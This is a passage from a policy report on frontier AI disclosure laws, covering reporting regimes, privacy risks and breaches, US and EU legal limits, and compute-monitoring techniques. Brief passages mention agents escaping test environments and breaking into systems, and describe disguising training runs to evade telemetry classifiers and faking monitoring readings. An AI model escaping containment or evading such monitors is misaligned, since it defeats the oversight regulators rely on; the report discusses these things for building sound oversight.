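|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine records | Inspectors, for citations | Investors | Fines and a lower share price | Part of a regular financial report | 13% fewer injuries |
| OSHA press releases | Inspectors | Workers | Bad publicity | Large penalties only | 73% fewer violations nearby |
| Aviation reports | The reporter, with questions from analysts | The FAA and airlines | Little, since reporting brings protection | Roughly 100,000 a year, sorted by analysts | Many more reports, unknown effect on crashes |
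| Bank reports | The bank | Police | Heavy fines for not filing | 26 million a year | Unknown effect on crime |
| New York City hiring audits | An auditor, if the employer says the law applies | Applicants and the city | Modest fines, rarely enforced | Few | 18 audits from 391 employers |

A credible penalty helps, but its effect depends on what it punishes. Mine operators and employers had a reason to fix dangerous conditions because those conditions could cost them money. Banks mainly risk fines for not filing reports, so they have a reason to file. Aviation regulators reduce the penalty for mistakes because they need information that only the person who made the mistake has.

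Whether someone sorts the reports matters more than how many there are. NASA's analysts read each of the many reports they receive and pass on the urgent ones. FinCEN mostly stores reports until an investigator searches for a name, so a warning about someone nobody suspects can easily go unread.

SB 53 does well on volume because so few companies have to report, but it does worse on the other conditions. Developers establish most of the facts themselves. The maximum penalty per violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and Cal OES can't order a company to fix anything. Bommasani and colleagues found a similar lesson in consumer products and energy, where industry expertise worked best alongside independent checks of safety claims.

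### Why the comparison can't settle the question for AI

The mine study could detect a 13% drop because thousands of mines report injuries every year. Suppose eight AI developers average one serious incident each per year, and a disclosure law reduces the total by the same 13%, from 8 to about 7. Chance alone would often change the yearly total by two or three. If the incidents were independent, researchers would need about 53 years of data before the law and 53 years after it to have even a 50% chance of a statistically significant result.

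Catastrophes would be even rarer, and the first could be too destructive to wait for as evidence. A law that reduces frequent injuries may also do little about a rare disaster with different causes.

Researchers will therefore have to measure more frequent events, such as how quickly developers discover that an agent has escaped a test environment and how often a warning from one company leads another to fix the same flaw. To show that a law caused any improvement, they would also need a comparison group, such as developers below the revenue threshold, though those companies may differ too much from the largest ones for a fair comparison.

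## What privacy is lost when the information is collected

Other fields already provide good evidence of what happens to personal data once someone collects it, though it could take decades to find out whether disclosure rules make AI safer. How much privacy is lost depends heavily on the rule. New York's register of AI developers will name at most a couple of hundred people, whereas identity checks on a popular chatbot could cover hundreds of millions.

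### People and companies at risk

| Requirement | Whose personal information it covers | What business information it covers |
|---|---|---|
| State registration | Three contacts per developer and its main owners | Who has invested in a private company |
| Safety and incident reports | Almost nobody, unless a report describes a victim or user | Capabilities, internal use and weaknesses in safeguards |
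| Cloud identity checks | Customers and their beneficial owners | Planned training runs and past security breaches |
| ID checks on AI users | Anyone who wants a restricted feature | Little, unless the user is working for a company |
| Reports to the police | Users and the people they write about | Little |

Personal privacy protects people from exposure, while commercial confidentiality mostly protects the value of what a company knows. The harm from losing personal privacy can last longer, because a stolen fingerprint identifies the same person for life, whereas a stolen training plan may be worthless to competitors after two years. Keeping some business secrets also protects the public. For example, a description of what a developer's monitoring misses could help an attacker.

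A disclosure rule can burden companies with very little loss of personal privacy. Under California's SB 53, for example, a developer can report an incident without naming anyone.

### Breaches of governments and identity checkers

In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) discovered that hackers had stolen its records of background checks on current, former and prospective federal workers. OPM (2015) counted 21.5 million victims. It first estimated that 1.1 million of them had their fingerprints stolen, then raised the figure to 5.6 million. According to an OPM statement in the Homeland Security Digital Library, 1.8 million of the victims, mostly applicants' spouses or partners, had never applied for a check themselves. An announcement on the website of the 446th Airlift Wing, an Air Force Reserve unit, warned that the theft might also include people checked before 2000. US officials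 blamed hackers linked to China, so the theft also threatened the national security that the background checks were meant to protect.

Companies that check identities have also lost documents. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) says hackers may have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users of the chat platform. A contractor, 5CA, had used the photos to review appeals about users' ages. The hackers claimed to have over 2 million photos, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. BeyondMachines (2025) reports that 5CA denied any breach of its systems. OpenAI has also used a contractor, Persona, to check IDs, and Fortune (2026) describes the scrutiny Persona faced over its work for Discord.

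A much larger theft came to light in September 2026. IDScan checks driver's licenses for businesses such as car rental companies and cannabis shops, and it kept the scans in its cloud. Whittaker (2026), in *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*, reports that the company's preliminary estimate was 13 to 15 million victims, but the hackers claimed to have over 150 million licenses. IDScan said the hackers had access for at least five months and that it learned of the breach partly from the FBI. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack*, adds that the stolen data included scans of senior military and intelligence officials' documents and many medical cannabis cards, so age checks exposed information about customers' health.

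Company registers can leak as well. For five months until March 2026, a flaw in the UK register's website exposed the private pages of five million companies, including directors' home addresses, according to Neidle (2026) in *Companies House flaw exposed five million directors and enabled company hijacking*. HSF Kramer (2026) traces the flaw to an update made as part of reforms to make companies more transparent. At first, the register had no evidence that anyone had misused the flaw, according to the Chartered Governance Institute's *Companies House WebFiling security issue*.

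Regulators' files on business secrets attract hackers too. In January 2024, hackers broke into a system where the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency kept chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their weaknesses. The agency still had these files even though its authority to demand the information had lapsed six months earlier. It found no evidence that the hackers had copied anything. Cal OES's files will be similarly attractive to hackers if AI developers tell it in detail where their safeguards fail.

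### How size, sensitivity and time affect the loss

Suppose every database has a 1% chance each year of a breach that reveals everything in it. A register naming 100 people would then expose one person a year on average, while a database of 100 million users would expose one million. The losses would be uneven, because the larger database would expose nobody in most years and all 100 million users in about one year in a hundred. It is also a more attractive target, although its owner can probably afford better security.

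The harm from a leak depends on how sensitive the records are, as well as how many there are. A leak of a million email addresses might do less harm than a leak of 10,000 passports linked to conversations about mental illness, because a blackmailer could use the passports to find the people who had those conversations. Zach Edwards, a privacy expert whom Whittaker interviewed, considers the IDScan breach especially damaging because the data link people's names, addresses and photos.

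The number of people at risk also depends on how long a company keeps its records. If it checks 10 million new people a year and keeps their IDs for ten years, it will eventually hold 100 million. If it deletes each ID after 30 days, it will hold only about 820,000, and the average number of people exposed each year will fall from one million to about 8,200. Deletion helps less if hackers go unnoticed. With five months of access, they could copy each new ID before the company deleted it, about 5 million in all.

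### What people stopped reading after the Snowden leaks

Collecting data can do harm even if nobody steals it, because people who think they are being watched may avoid legal activities. In June 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency was monitoring online communications on a vast scale. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) investigated whether people read less about terrorism on Wikipedia after the leaks.

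Penney took terrorism-related terms such as "dirty bomb" from a list that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, and found 48 matching articles in English. He counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. The average fell 19%, from 2.78 million before the leaks to 2.25 million afterward.

He then fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after the leaks, to distinguish a sudden drop from a gradual decline. He estimated an immediate drop in views of over 30%, or just under 25% without the article on Hamas, whose readership had jumped during two conflicts in Gaza. Excluding that article, monthly views had been rising before the leaks and fell steadily after them.

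Some of this drop had nothing to do with terrorism, because views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15% at the same time, a difference of about 10 percentage points. Penney also compared the 30 articles most likely to raise privacy concerns with articles on less sensitive subjects. Views of the sensitive articles fell by 26%, while views of articles about infrastructure, such as bridges, fell by only 2%. The comparison with articles about security agencies was less clear, because views of those articles fell by 19% in one analysis but by a statistically insignificant 7% after a correction for similarities between neighboring months.

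Penney had no true control group, since the surveillance could affect anyone, and he couldn't tell whether readers had found the same information elsewhere. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) points out that he counted only desktop views of the articles while readers were moving to phones. This shift might explain part of the long decline, but not a sudden drop in one month. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 could also have increased interest in terrorism just before the leaks, making the later fall look larger. The data end in August 2014, so they can't show whether the effect lasted.

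The study is fairly good evidence that surveillance discourages some lawful reading, but not of how much it does so, and it is only indirect evidence about AI. The effect could be stronger for chatbots, because a conversation reveals more than a page view and some companies say publicly that they refer users to the police. A novelist might avoid asking how a shooting unfolds. Someone with violent thoughts might stop confiding in a chatbot that would have directed them to a crisis service, or switch to an open-weight model on their own computer.

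### When governments find a new use for the data

Officials may also use data for purposes other than the one they gave when they collected it. In 2020, Singapore's government introduced TraceTogether, a program that recorded which people had been near each other, and promised to use the data only to trace COVID-19 infections. In January 2021, when nearly 80% of residents had joined, a minister told parliament that the police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations. The police had already tried to use it in a murder case. After public criticism, parliament limited police use to seven categories of serious crime.

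Promises like this are hard to keep because many people would support using such data to catch a murderer. Each new use can seem reasonable on its own, even if people would never have agreed to all of them at the start. Customer records that a government collected to find dangerous AI training runs could later interest its tax inspectors, immigration officers or trade negotiators.

A law could allow sharing of records about individual users or cloud customers to prevent or investigate AI incidents, and prohibit other uses. A ban on all sharing would go too far, because an office such as Cal OES may need to pass a warning to an agency that can act on it. Writing the limit into law would make it harder to abandon than Singapore's original promise.

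### People and customers shut out by the checks

An identity check excludes people who can't produce the right document. The World Bank estimated in 2023 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity. Others have documents that a particular company doesn't accept. An ID requirement for a specialized cybersecurity model would affect few of these people, but a requirement for all chatbots would shut many of them out of an everyday service.

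Reporting duties can also lead banks to exclude customers who have all their documents. GAO estimated in 2018 that 80% of banks near the US border with Mexico had closed accounts over money-laundering risks. The same share limited or refused accounts for customers they considered high-risk, because those customers drew extra attention from regulators. In 2015, a California bank that handled a large share of money transfers from the United States to Somalia closed the accounts of the companies sending them, although many Somali families relied on the money.

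Cloud companies could make the same calculation. If checking a foreign customer cost $1,000 a year and the customer brought in $500 in profit, the company would save money by closing the account, but it would still pay to check a customer spending $100 million. A broad rule would therefore exclude mostly small customers, who are the least likely to train a frontier model. Applying the rule only above a high computing threshold would avoid most of this harm.

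### Ordinary safeguards and the frontier AI laws

Four ordinary safeguards can reduce these harms without any new technology. The state frontier AI laws use some of them.

| Safeguard | How it helps | What the state laws do |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting less | Nobody can steal or misuse data that nobody has collected | Don't require names in incident reports, or owners' home addresses |
| Short retention | Limits how many records a breach can reveal | Don't appear to set a date for the state to delete its records |
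| Restricted access | Reduces leaks and casual misuse | Exempt incident reports from public records requests; California also limits internal-use summaries to staff who need them |
| Separate custody | Keeps names apart from sensitive details, so a thief would need both sets of records | Don't require it |

The laws protect privacy best by limiting how much personal information they collect, which is the most reliable safeguard. They do less to limit how long that information is kept. New York and Illinois even ask private developers about former owners. Having a body other than the regulator hold the records works well for NASA's aviation reports, but it would add little protection here because the filings name so few people.

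These safeguards matter far more for the companies that check users' IDs. Smalley reports that the journalist Brian Krebs has found more than two dozen identity-checking companies that store scans, often by default, and that businesses using them often have to pay extra to stop it. A law could reverse that default. McConvey (2026) notes in *IDScan confirms breach after 170M identity documents put up for sale* that the IDScan breach has also revived debate over whether such companies should replace the original image with a token, a code that stands in for the document.

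Deleting data also reduces safety. A company that keeps nothing about the users it bans can't recognize them when they return, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did. It could keep a short record of each ban for several years but delete the ID scan within days.

### Whether companies already have the data

Supporters of disclosure rules can reply that companies already hold much of this information, so requiring it by law takes away little more privacy. A chatbot company already has its users' conversations and often their payment details. This reply is strongest for the state registers, because most large developers' addresses and many of their investors are publicly known.

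Disclosure requirements could make companies collect information they don't already have. Allison and Triolo note that cloud companies routinely collect names and addresses but might need new procedures to learn how customers train and test their models. A passport scan would also give chatbot companies new information about most users, and it would link a verified name to conversations that might otherwise be hard to trace.

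Even if the company already has the data, giving the government a copy creates a second target for hackers. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of being breached in a year, the chance that at least one leaks that year is almost 2%. A duty to keep records, like the one in California's vetoed SB 1047, can add to the risk by forcing a company to hold data it would otherwise have deleted.

The government can also do things with the data that a company can't. A chatbot company that misreads a conversation can close the user's account, but the police can question the user, search their home or arrest them. Reporting a conversation to the police can therefore harm an innocent user far more than the company's collection of it did, even if the report contains nothing the company didn't already know.

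## Legal limits on compelled disclosure

The US Constitution and EU law restrict what governments can make AI companies disclose. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, the First limits the government's power to make people speak, and the Fifth requires the government to pay for property it takes, which can include trade secrets. The EU has more detailed rules on which data officials may collect and whom they may share it with.

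No US court has yet ruled on a law that makes cloud companies report AI training. In *Compute Monitoring*, a student note in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, Lu (2025) predicts that courts would probably let the government require reports on how much computing power a customer uses, but probably wouldn't let it make the cloud company open the customer's encrypted data.

To stop such an inspection under the Fourth Amendment, a customer would have to show that the cloud company was acting for the government and that the customer had a reasonable expectation of privacy. The government could reply that the customer gave up that expectation by sharing the data with the company or accepting its terms of service.

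### When a company searches on the government's behalf

The Fourth Amendment applies to the government and anyone acting as its agent. If Amazon looks through a customer's files for its own reasons and finds evidence of a crime, the police can generally use what it found. If the government makes Amazon look, Amazon becomes its agent, and the search usually needs a warrant.

The Supreme Court has given no clear test for telling these situations apart. Some appeals courts ask whether the government knew of and accepted the search, and whether the company intended to help. Others ask whether the law compelled the search, or whether the company was performing a public function or cooperating with officials.

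Many of the cases concern child sexual abuse material, which US companies must report but don't have to look for. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court held that Google was not a government agent, because no law required it to scan its customers' files. Companies can also cite their own business reasons for searching, and in another case Facebook's bare statement that it had such a reason was enough.

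Lu thinks the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would not have made cloud companies government agents, because they would have had to report only the training they knew about. That may be optimistic, since the proposal's definition of "knowledge" included willful blindness, which would have pressed a cautious company to investigate. A rule that expressly required companies to inspect training data would be much easier to challenge, because cloud companies don't appear to do this now and could hardly claim to be doing it for business reasons.

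The same reasoning applies to chatbots. OpenAI scans conversations under its own policy, so a court would probably not treat the scans as government searches, even when OpenAI reports what it finds to the police. If a law required every chatbot company to scan for planned violence, defendants could argue that the scan was an illegal search and ask the court to exclude the evidence. A duty to report only the threats that a company has already found would carry less of this risk.

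The need for a warrant can also depend on whether a person at the company has read the material. Two appeals courts have held that officials needed a warrant to open files that a company's software had flagged but no employee had viewed. Two others disagreed, one because the software reliably matched files to known illegal images. Software that guesses whether a conversation is dangerous makes far more mistakes, so human review before a referral protects both the user and any resulting case.

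### Whether cloud customers can expect privacy

Courts ask whether a person actually expected privacy and whether society accepts that expectation as reasonable. A customer who encrypts data clearly expects privacy. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers keep their own encryption keys and offer confidential computing, which hides data from the cloud company even while its chips process it.

It is harder to say whether the expectation is reasonable. Lu compares encryption to a lock on a briefcase, which courts have treated as a sign that the contents are private. The law professor Orin Kerr rejected this comparison in a 2001 article, arguing that encryption is more like writing in code or in a foreign language. If the police lawfully obtain a letter in a language they can't read, they don't need a warrant to translate it.

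Kerr's critics reply that a translator can work out a foreign language from general knowledge, but nobody can guess a modern encryption key. This explains why encryption is more secure than a code, but it doesn't fully answer Kerr, whose argument is about material the police already hold. Inspecting cloud data is different because the government would first have to get the data from the customer's account.

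The U.S. Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Chatrie v. United States* makes the dispute over encryption less important. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, the police used a warrant to get Google's records of phones that had been within 150 meters of it. The records led them to Okello Chatrie. The majority held that obtaining even two hours of someone's phone location records is a search. It compared these records to emails, documents and photographs, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when they are on Google's servers. This reasoning doesn't depend on encryption, so a cloud customer might be able to expect privacy even if Kerr is right.

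Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have relied on property rights. He also wrote that the government conducted a search when it compelled Google to look through Chatrie's data, which supports Lu's view of companies that search under orders.

*Chatrie* doesn't settle the question for AI developers. The ruling covers only location records, and the majority emphasized the "ordinary things cell-phone users do", which don't include renting 10,000 chips. Justice Samuel Alito's dissent also cites an older rule that officials may inspect businesses in "pervasively regulated industries" without a warrant. The Supreme Court has applied that rule to mines and gun dealers. If Congress regulated frontier AI as closely, inspectors might gain similar powers.

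In 2015, the Supreme Court refused to treat hotels as a closely regulated industry. It struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made hotels show their guest lists to the police on demand, because a hotel could not have a neutral party review the demand before facing a penalty. An AI disclosure law would therefore be legally safer if it let companies contest a demand before they had to comply.

Foreign customers, the main concern of the 2024 proposal, may have less protection. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment didn't apply to a search of a nonresident foreigner's home in Mexico. It is less clear whether it applies to a foreigner's data on a server in Virginia.

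### Why usage records have less protection than content

Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied this rule to bank records in 1976 and to the phone numbers a person dials in 1979. The Court distinguished the numbers, which the phone company needed to connect and bill calls, from what callers said.

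Lu makes the same distinction for cloud computing. A provider records how many chips a customer rents, and for how long, for billing. The government can probably demand these records without a warrant. The customer's encrypted training data is more like the contents of a phone call, because the provider stores it but has no business reason to read it.

In *Chatrie*, as in a similar 2018 case, the Supreme Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine to phone location records. It reasoned that these records are extremely revealing and that people don't truly choose to share them. Neither reason helps a company that wants to hide the size of a training run. A total of 69 million chip-hours doesn't reveal personal details such as medical history, and the customer negotiated the purchase. Bank records also remain unprotected, as Alito points out. In 1974, the Court upheld banks' duty to report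 large cash transactions, which is the closest precedent for requiring reports on large computing customers.

Chatbot conversations are harder to classify. Pennsylvania's highest court ruled in 2025 that people generally can't expect privacy in unprotected Google search records, according to the lawyer William Fallon. A chatbot conversation begins much like a search, but it can be as personal as an email, and users often return to it later. After *Chatrie*, courts will probably treat it more like an email, though Alito complains that the majority drew no clear line.

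### Terms of service as consent

A search doesn't need a warrant if the person agrees to it, and almost every cloud customer has accepted terms of service. Courts disagree about whether accepting them counts as consent. In 2020, a federal court in California held that a Microsoft customer had consented to a search of his cloud folders, because the terms allowed Microsoft to look at the files to enforce its rules. Ten years earlier, an appeals court had held that a customer's emails were still private despite a similar clause, just as a hotel guest who lets cleaners into the room hasn't agreed to let the police search it.

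Kerr argues that terms of service should be irrelevant to consent. Lu notes that the three big cloud companies' terms leave customers in control of their data, and that none includes a clause stating that the company will monitor content for the police. The companies could add such a clause, but a court might doubt that customers had agreed freely if the government required it and every provider included it.

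*Chatrie* weakens the argument from consent without ruling on it. Google told its users that it might share information with law enforcement, and Chatrie had turned on location tracking himself. The majority still found that he hadn't meaningfully shared a full record of his movements.

Even if a customer wins on all these points, the government can still inspect the data with a warrant. To get one, it would need probable cause to believe the data contains evidence of a crime, and renting many chips isn't a crime. The Fourth Amendment therefore mainly restricts routine inspections, and officials can still investigate a particular customer they have reason to suspect.

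### The Zauderer test for compelled statements

Companies can also object that a disclosure law makes them say something against their will. Courts are most lenient toward such laws when they apply the test from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). There, the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no fee unless they won to mention that losing clients might owe court costs.

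Under *Zauderer*, the government can require a statement in commercial speech if it is purely factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, and if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial government interest. A law that fails this test usually faces a stricter one. The most demanding is strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws survive it.

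**The date and size of a training run.** A rule might require a cloud company to report that a customer's training run started on 3 March and used 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Lu expects courts to uphold such a rule because the statement is factual, the company already has the figures and national security is a substantial interest. The company could argue that the rule won't work because customers can split their training between providers, but courts applying *Zauderer* tend to defer to the government on whether a rule will work.

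The 2024 proposal would have made cloud companies judge whether a customer's model could help hackers, so their reports might not have counted as purely factual. In 2023, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked a required cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about whether it causes cancer. Experts disagree at least as much about whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

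**An order to build a decryption tool.** In 2016, the FBI wanted Apple to write software to bypass the security of a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple argued that this would be compelled speech, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts resolved the question. Some courts have treated computer code as speech when it expresses ideas, but not when it only performs a function. Lu argues that a cloud company's encryption does both, because it carries out a public promise of privacy. An order to break that promise for every customer would be hard to call narrowly tailored, since few customers train dangerous models and the worst of those who do could add their own encryption.

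This is the least certain part of Lu's argument. Since 1994, US law has required phone companies to build their networks so that the police can carry out wiretaps. But it generally doesn't make them decrypt calls when they don't hold the key, so it is a weaker precedent for an order to defeat a customer's own encryption. Such an order would be most vulnerable to legal challenge if the government also planned to use the tool without warrants, because customers could then rely on the Fourth Amendment.

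### X Corp. v. Bonta as a warning for safety reports

Developers could object to safety reports for the same reason cloud companies could object to judging their customers' models. X, formerly Twitter, sued over a 2022 California law that required large social media companies to report to the state attorney general twice a year on how they defined and moderated content such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation.

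A trial judge applied *Zauderer* and let the law stand. In September 2024, the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. The court held that the reports were not commercial speech, because they didn't propose a sale and required companies to take positions on controversial subjects. It applied strict scrutiny and found that the reporting requirement would probably fail. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the requirement.

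The same court's ruling a month earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, may be more worrying for AI regulators. It blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess how their products might harm children and give the assessments to the attorney general on request. The court objected to the state making businesses give opinions about potential harm, even though the law kept the assessments confidential.

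SB 53 also requires developers to assess harm and send summaries to the state, so a developer that didn't want to tell Cal OES how dangerous its internal model was could cite both rulings. California would have better arguments this time. Developers write their own safety frameworks, and whether a model could cause more than 50 deaths is a much less political question than what counts as hate speech. The state also has a very strong interest in preventing a catastrophe.

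Lawmakers can reduce this risk by asking for facts wherever possible. "The model solved 40 of 100 hacking tasks" is a fact, even if people disagree about what it means. A developer can also state as fact that its agents broke into another company's systems, but it must judge whether deception "materially increased" catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI's proposed replacement for that condition would therefore be easier to defend in court.

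### xAI's fight over trade secrets

Trade secrets are a kind of property, and a law that makes a company publish them can destroy their value. In 1984, the US Supreme Court held that the government's disclosure of Monsanto's secret pesticide data could be a taking of property if the government had promised to keep the data confidential, but not if Monsanto had submitted it knowing that the government might release it. In 2002, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand.

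The leading AI case concerns AB 2013, a California law that has applied since January 2026. It requires generative AI developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data covering twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, sued three days before the law took effect and called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. xAI also argued that the law compelled speech and was too vague.

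On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI data disclosure law while xAI's case against it continued. He found that xAI hadn't shown that the law would affect its trade secrets (Weld, 2026, *XAI Fails To Block California's Disclosure Law*) or that the company was likely to win its free speech claim (Insurance Journal, 2026, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*). Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* cautions that the judge ruled only that xAI had not met the high standard for emergency relief, not that the law is constitutional.

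xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. California argues that the summaries help consumers choose between products and are therefore "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). If the court agrees, the more lenient *Zauderer* test will probably apply. The judges heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, notes.

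The law may be easier to defend because it requires so little disclosure. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok was trained on one of her drawings. She may learn from a summary where a dataset came from and when the company collected it, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. Such a list would be far more useful to her, but it would also give xAI a much stronger trade-secret claim. A confidential filing would avoid most of this conflict because competitors would never see it, but it wouldn't help the illustrator.

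In November 2026, the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked the state from requiring reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. Companies can measure the fuel they burn but have to forecast climate risk, much as AI developers can measure the size of a training run but have to forecast the danger of the resulting model.

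### What EU officials may collect and share

The EU has no close equivalent of *Zauderer*, and the AI Act requires developers to give opinions as well as facts. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and most developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data. EU law is stricter about how the information is handled.

Under the data minimization principle of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), companies and public bodies may collect personal data only if it is "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for their purpose. If a user's conversation with a chatbot led to an accident, for example, the developer might need to send the AI Office the relevant messages, but probably not the user's name or a year of other conversations. The GDPR covers only personal data, so it does not limit disclosure of a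 company's FLOP count.

Article 78 of the AI Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code, to request only data strictly necessary for assessing risks and using their powers, and to secure what they receive. They must delete the data once they no longer need it, which the US state laws don't appear to require. These duties have exceptions, so a company can't cite confidentiality to withhold information that the AI Office is entitled to request.

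The same article lets the European Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but only where necessary and under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The AI Office would need such an agreement before it could send Cal OES a confidential report on the Hugging Face break-in. The agreement would be easier to negotiate because California exempts incident reports from public records requests. If a report contained personal data, the GDPR's rules on transfers abroad would also apply, which is a good reason to remove names first.

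European law also protects private communications from mass inspection. The Digital Services Act bars any general requirement that online services monitor what their users store or send, though it is unclear how far the act covers chatbots. In February 2024, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia for requiring the messaging service Telegram to help decrypt messages. The court reasoned that a backdoor would weaken security for all users, including those not under suspicion. Its rulings bind all EU member states in cases against them, so a European backdoor law would face the same objection.

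The ratings below are predictions, and they assume that information goes only to officials unless the table says otherwise.

| Demand | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Names of a developer's owners and contacts | Safe | Safe if officials need them; opening owners' names to everyone is probably barred |
| Date and size of a training run | Safe | Safe |
| Facts about an incident | Safe | Safe, with unnecessary personal data removed |
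| Published high-level summary of training data | Contestable, with xAI's appeal pending | Safe |
| A company's judgment of whether a model is dangerous | Contestable | Safe |
| Published details that reveal trade secrets | Contestable | Contestable |
| Routine inspection of cloud customers' encrypted data | Probably barred without a warrant | Contestable |
| Scanning all chatbot conversations for the police | Probably barred without a warrant | Probably barred |
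| A tool to decrypt any customer's data | Probably barred | Probably barred |

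## Technical checks that reveal less information

A regulator enforcing a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP needs to know whether a training run exceeded it, but doesn't need the training data, the model's design or even the exact total. Similarly, a chatbot company that has banned someone needs to recognize that person's next account, but doesn't need their name. If a technical check can answer these questions, neither the regulator nor the company has to collect the other information.

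Four methods could provide such answers.

| Method | What goes in | What the regulator or company sees | Whom it must trust | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage records | Billing data and readings from chips | Whether a job looks like training, and roughly how large it was | Whoever runs the chips | Providers already hold much of the data; detection works well in tests |
| Protected hardware | Code, data and measurements inside a sealed part of a chip | A signed result | The chipmaker, and anyone who can physically reach the chip | Chips are on sale, but their use for oversight is experimental |
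| Zero-knowledge proofs | Secret numbers, such as FLOP counts or model weights | Proof that a statement about the numbers is true | Whoever measured the numbers | Cheap for simple totals, far too expensive for a whole frontier training run |
| Anonymous credentials | An identity document, shown once to an issuer | Proof that the user holds a valid credential | The issuer | Early public use, largely for age checks and digital IDs |

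### What usage records reveal about a job

Cloud companies' bills already show roughly how much computation a customer used. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains how a provider could refine that estimate and work out whether the customer was training a model.

To estimate the amount, the provider multiplies the number of chips by their maximum speed, the share of that speed the customer used, and the time. For example, 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% of a maximum speed of about 10^15 operations per second would perform

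60,000 × 10^15 × 0.34 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 operations.

The provider can assume a typical share of maximum speed or measure the real one.

The customer's total is an upper limit on the size of any single run. If a customer used 4 × 10^25 operations all year, the provider can rule out a run above 10^26 on its chips without further checks. If the total was 3 × 10^26, the customer might have trained one huge model or spent the year answering users' questions with an existing one, so the provider has to classify the jobs.

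Large training runs have a recognizable pattern. They typically use tens of thousands of linked chips, keep them steadily busy, pass data between them in regular ways and exchange little data with the internet. In six interviews with cloud companies, Heim and colleagues learned that providers often already collect data on such activity to improve their services. The researchers suggest that customers declare what a large job is for, so that the provider only has to investigate when its records don't match the declaration. The regulator could then receive only the mismatches that remain unexplained.

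Early classifiers identified AI jobs with about 95% accuracy, so a provider that checked 1,000 jobs would misclassify about 50. Heim and colleagues warn that this error rate may be too high if a mistake leads to a report to a regulator. The researchers who built these classifiers mostly ran the jobs themselves, under more uniform conditions than in a commercial data center.

More recent results are better. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) monitored Nvidia chips by taking nine readings every second, including power, temperature and memory use. Across about 1,400 runs on nine kinds of chip, their classifier was 98.2% accurate at detecting whether a chip was training a model.

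They then spent five rounds disguising training as other work and improving the classifier to catch it. On average, it detected about 95% of training under disguises that were new to it. When the people designing the disguise could study the classifier's inner workings, detection of new disguises fell to between 43% and 87%. Training spread across several chips was much harder to hide, and the classifier detected at least 99.6% of it. That is encouraging because frontier training needs thousands of chips, but the largest tests used only eight.

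Energy use also limits how well a developer can disguise training. Training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as just processing it, because training also requires working out how to change the model. A developer can spread the extra energy use over time, but can't avoid it without training less.

However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and use may stop being reliable as models do more computation when they answer questions. Reinforcement learning already blurs it, because the model has to generate many answers during training, and that work looks much like ordinary use.

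Heim and colleagues suggest tracking how fast a customer uses computation, as well as the total, to catch customers who split a run between providers. A customer working fast enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in three months would then stand out even if it switched providers after one month.

### Measurements that the operator can't fake

A developer that owns its data center also controls the software that reports what its chips are doing. It could send the regulator old readings from a permitted job while it trained a secret model. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say their results would hold against such a developer only if the chip took its readings where the developer couldn't alter them, signed them in a way that prevented reuse, and confirmed that nobody had replaced the monitoring software.

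Many chips already have some of the necessary technology. Nvidia's H100 and recent server processors from Intel and AMD support confidential computing, with a protected area that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. A regulator could use it as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip.
2. The developer loads a program that the regulator has approved, and the chip computes a short fingerprint of it.
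3. The program runs in the protected area. The chip signs the fingerprint, the result and a random number that the regulator has just sent.
4. The regulator checks the signature with the manufacturer's public records and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program. The random number shows that the result is new.

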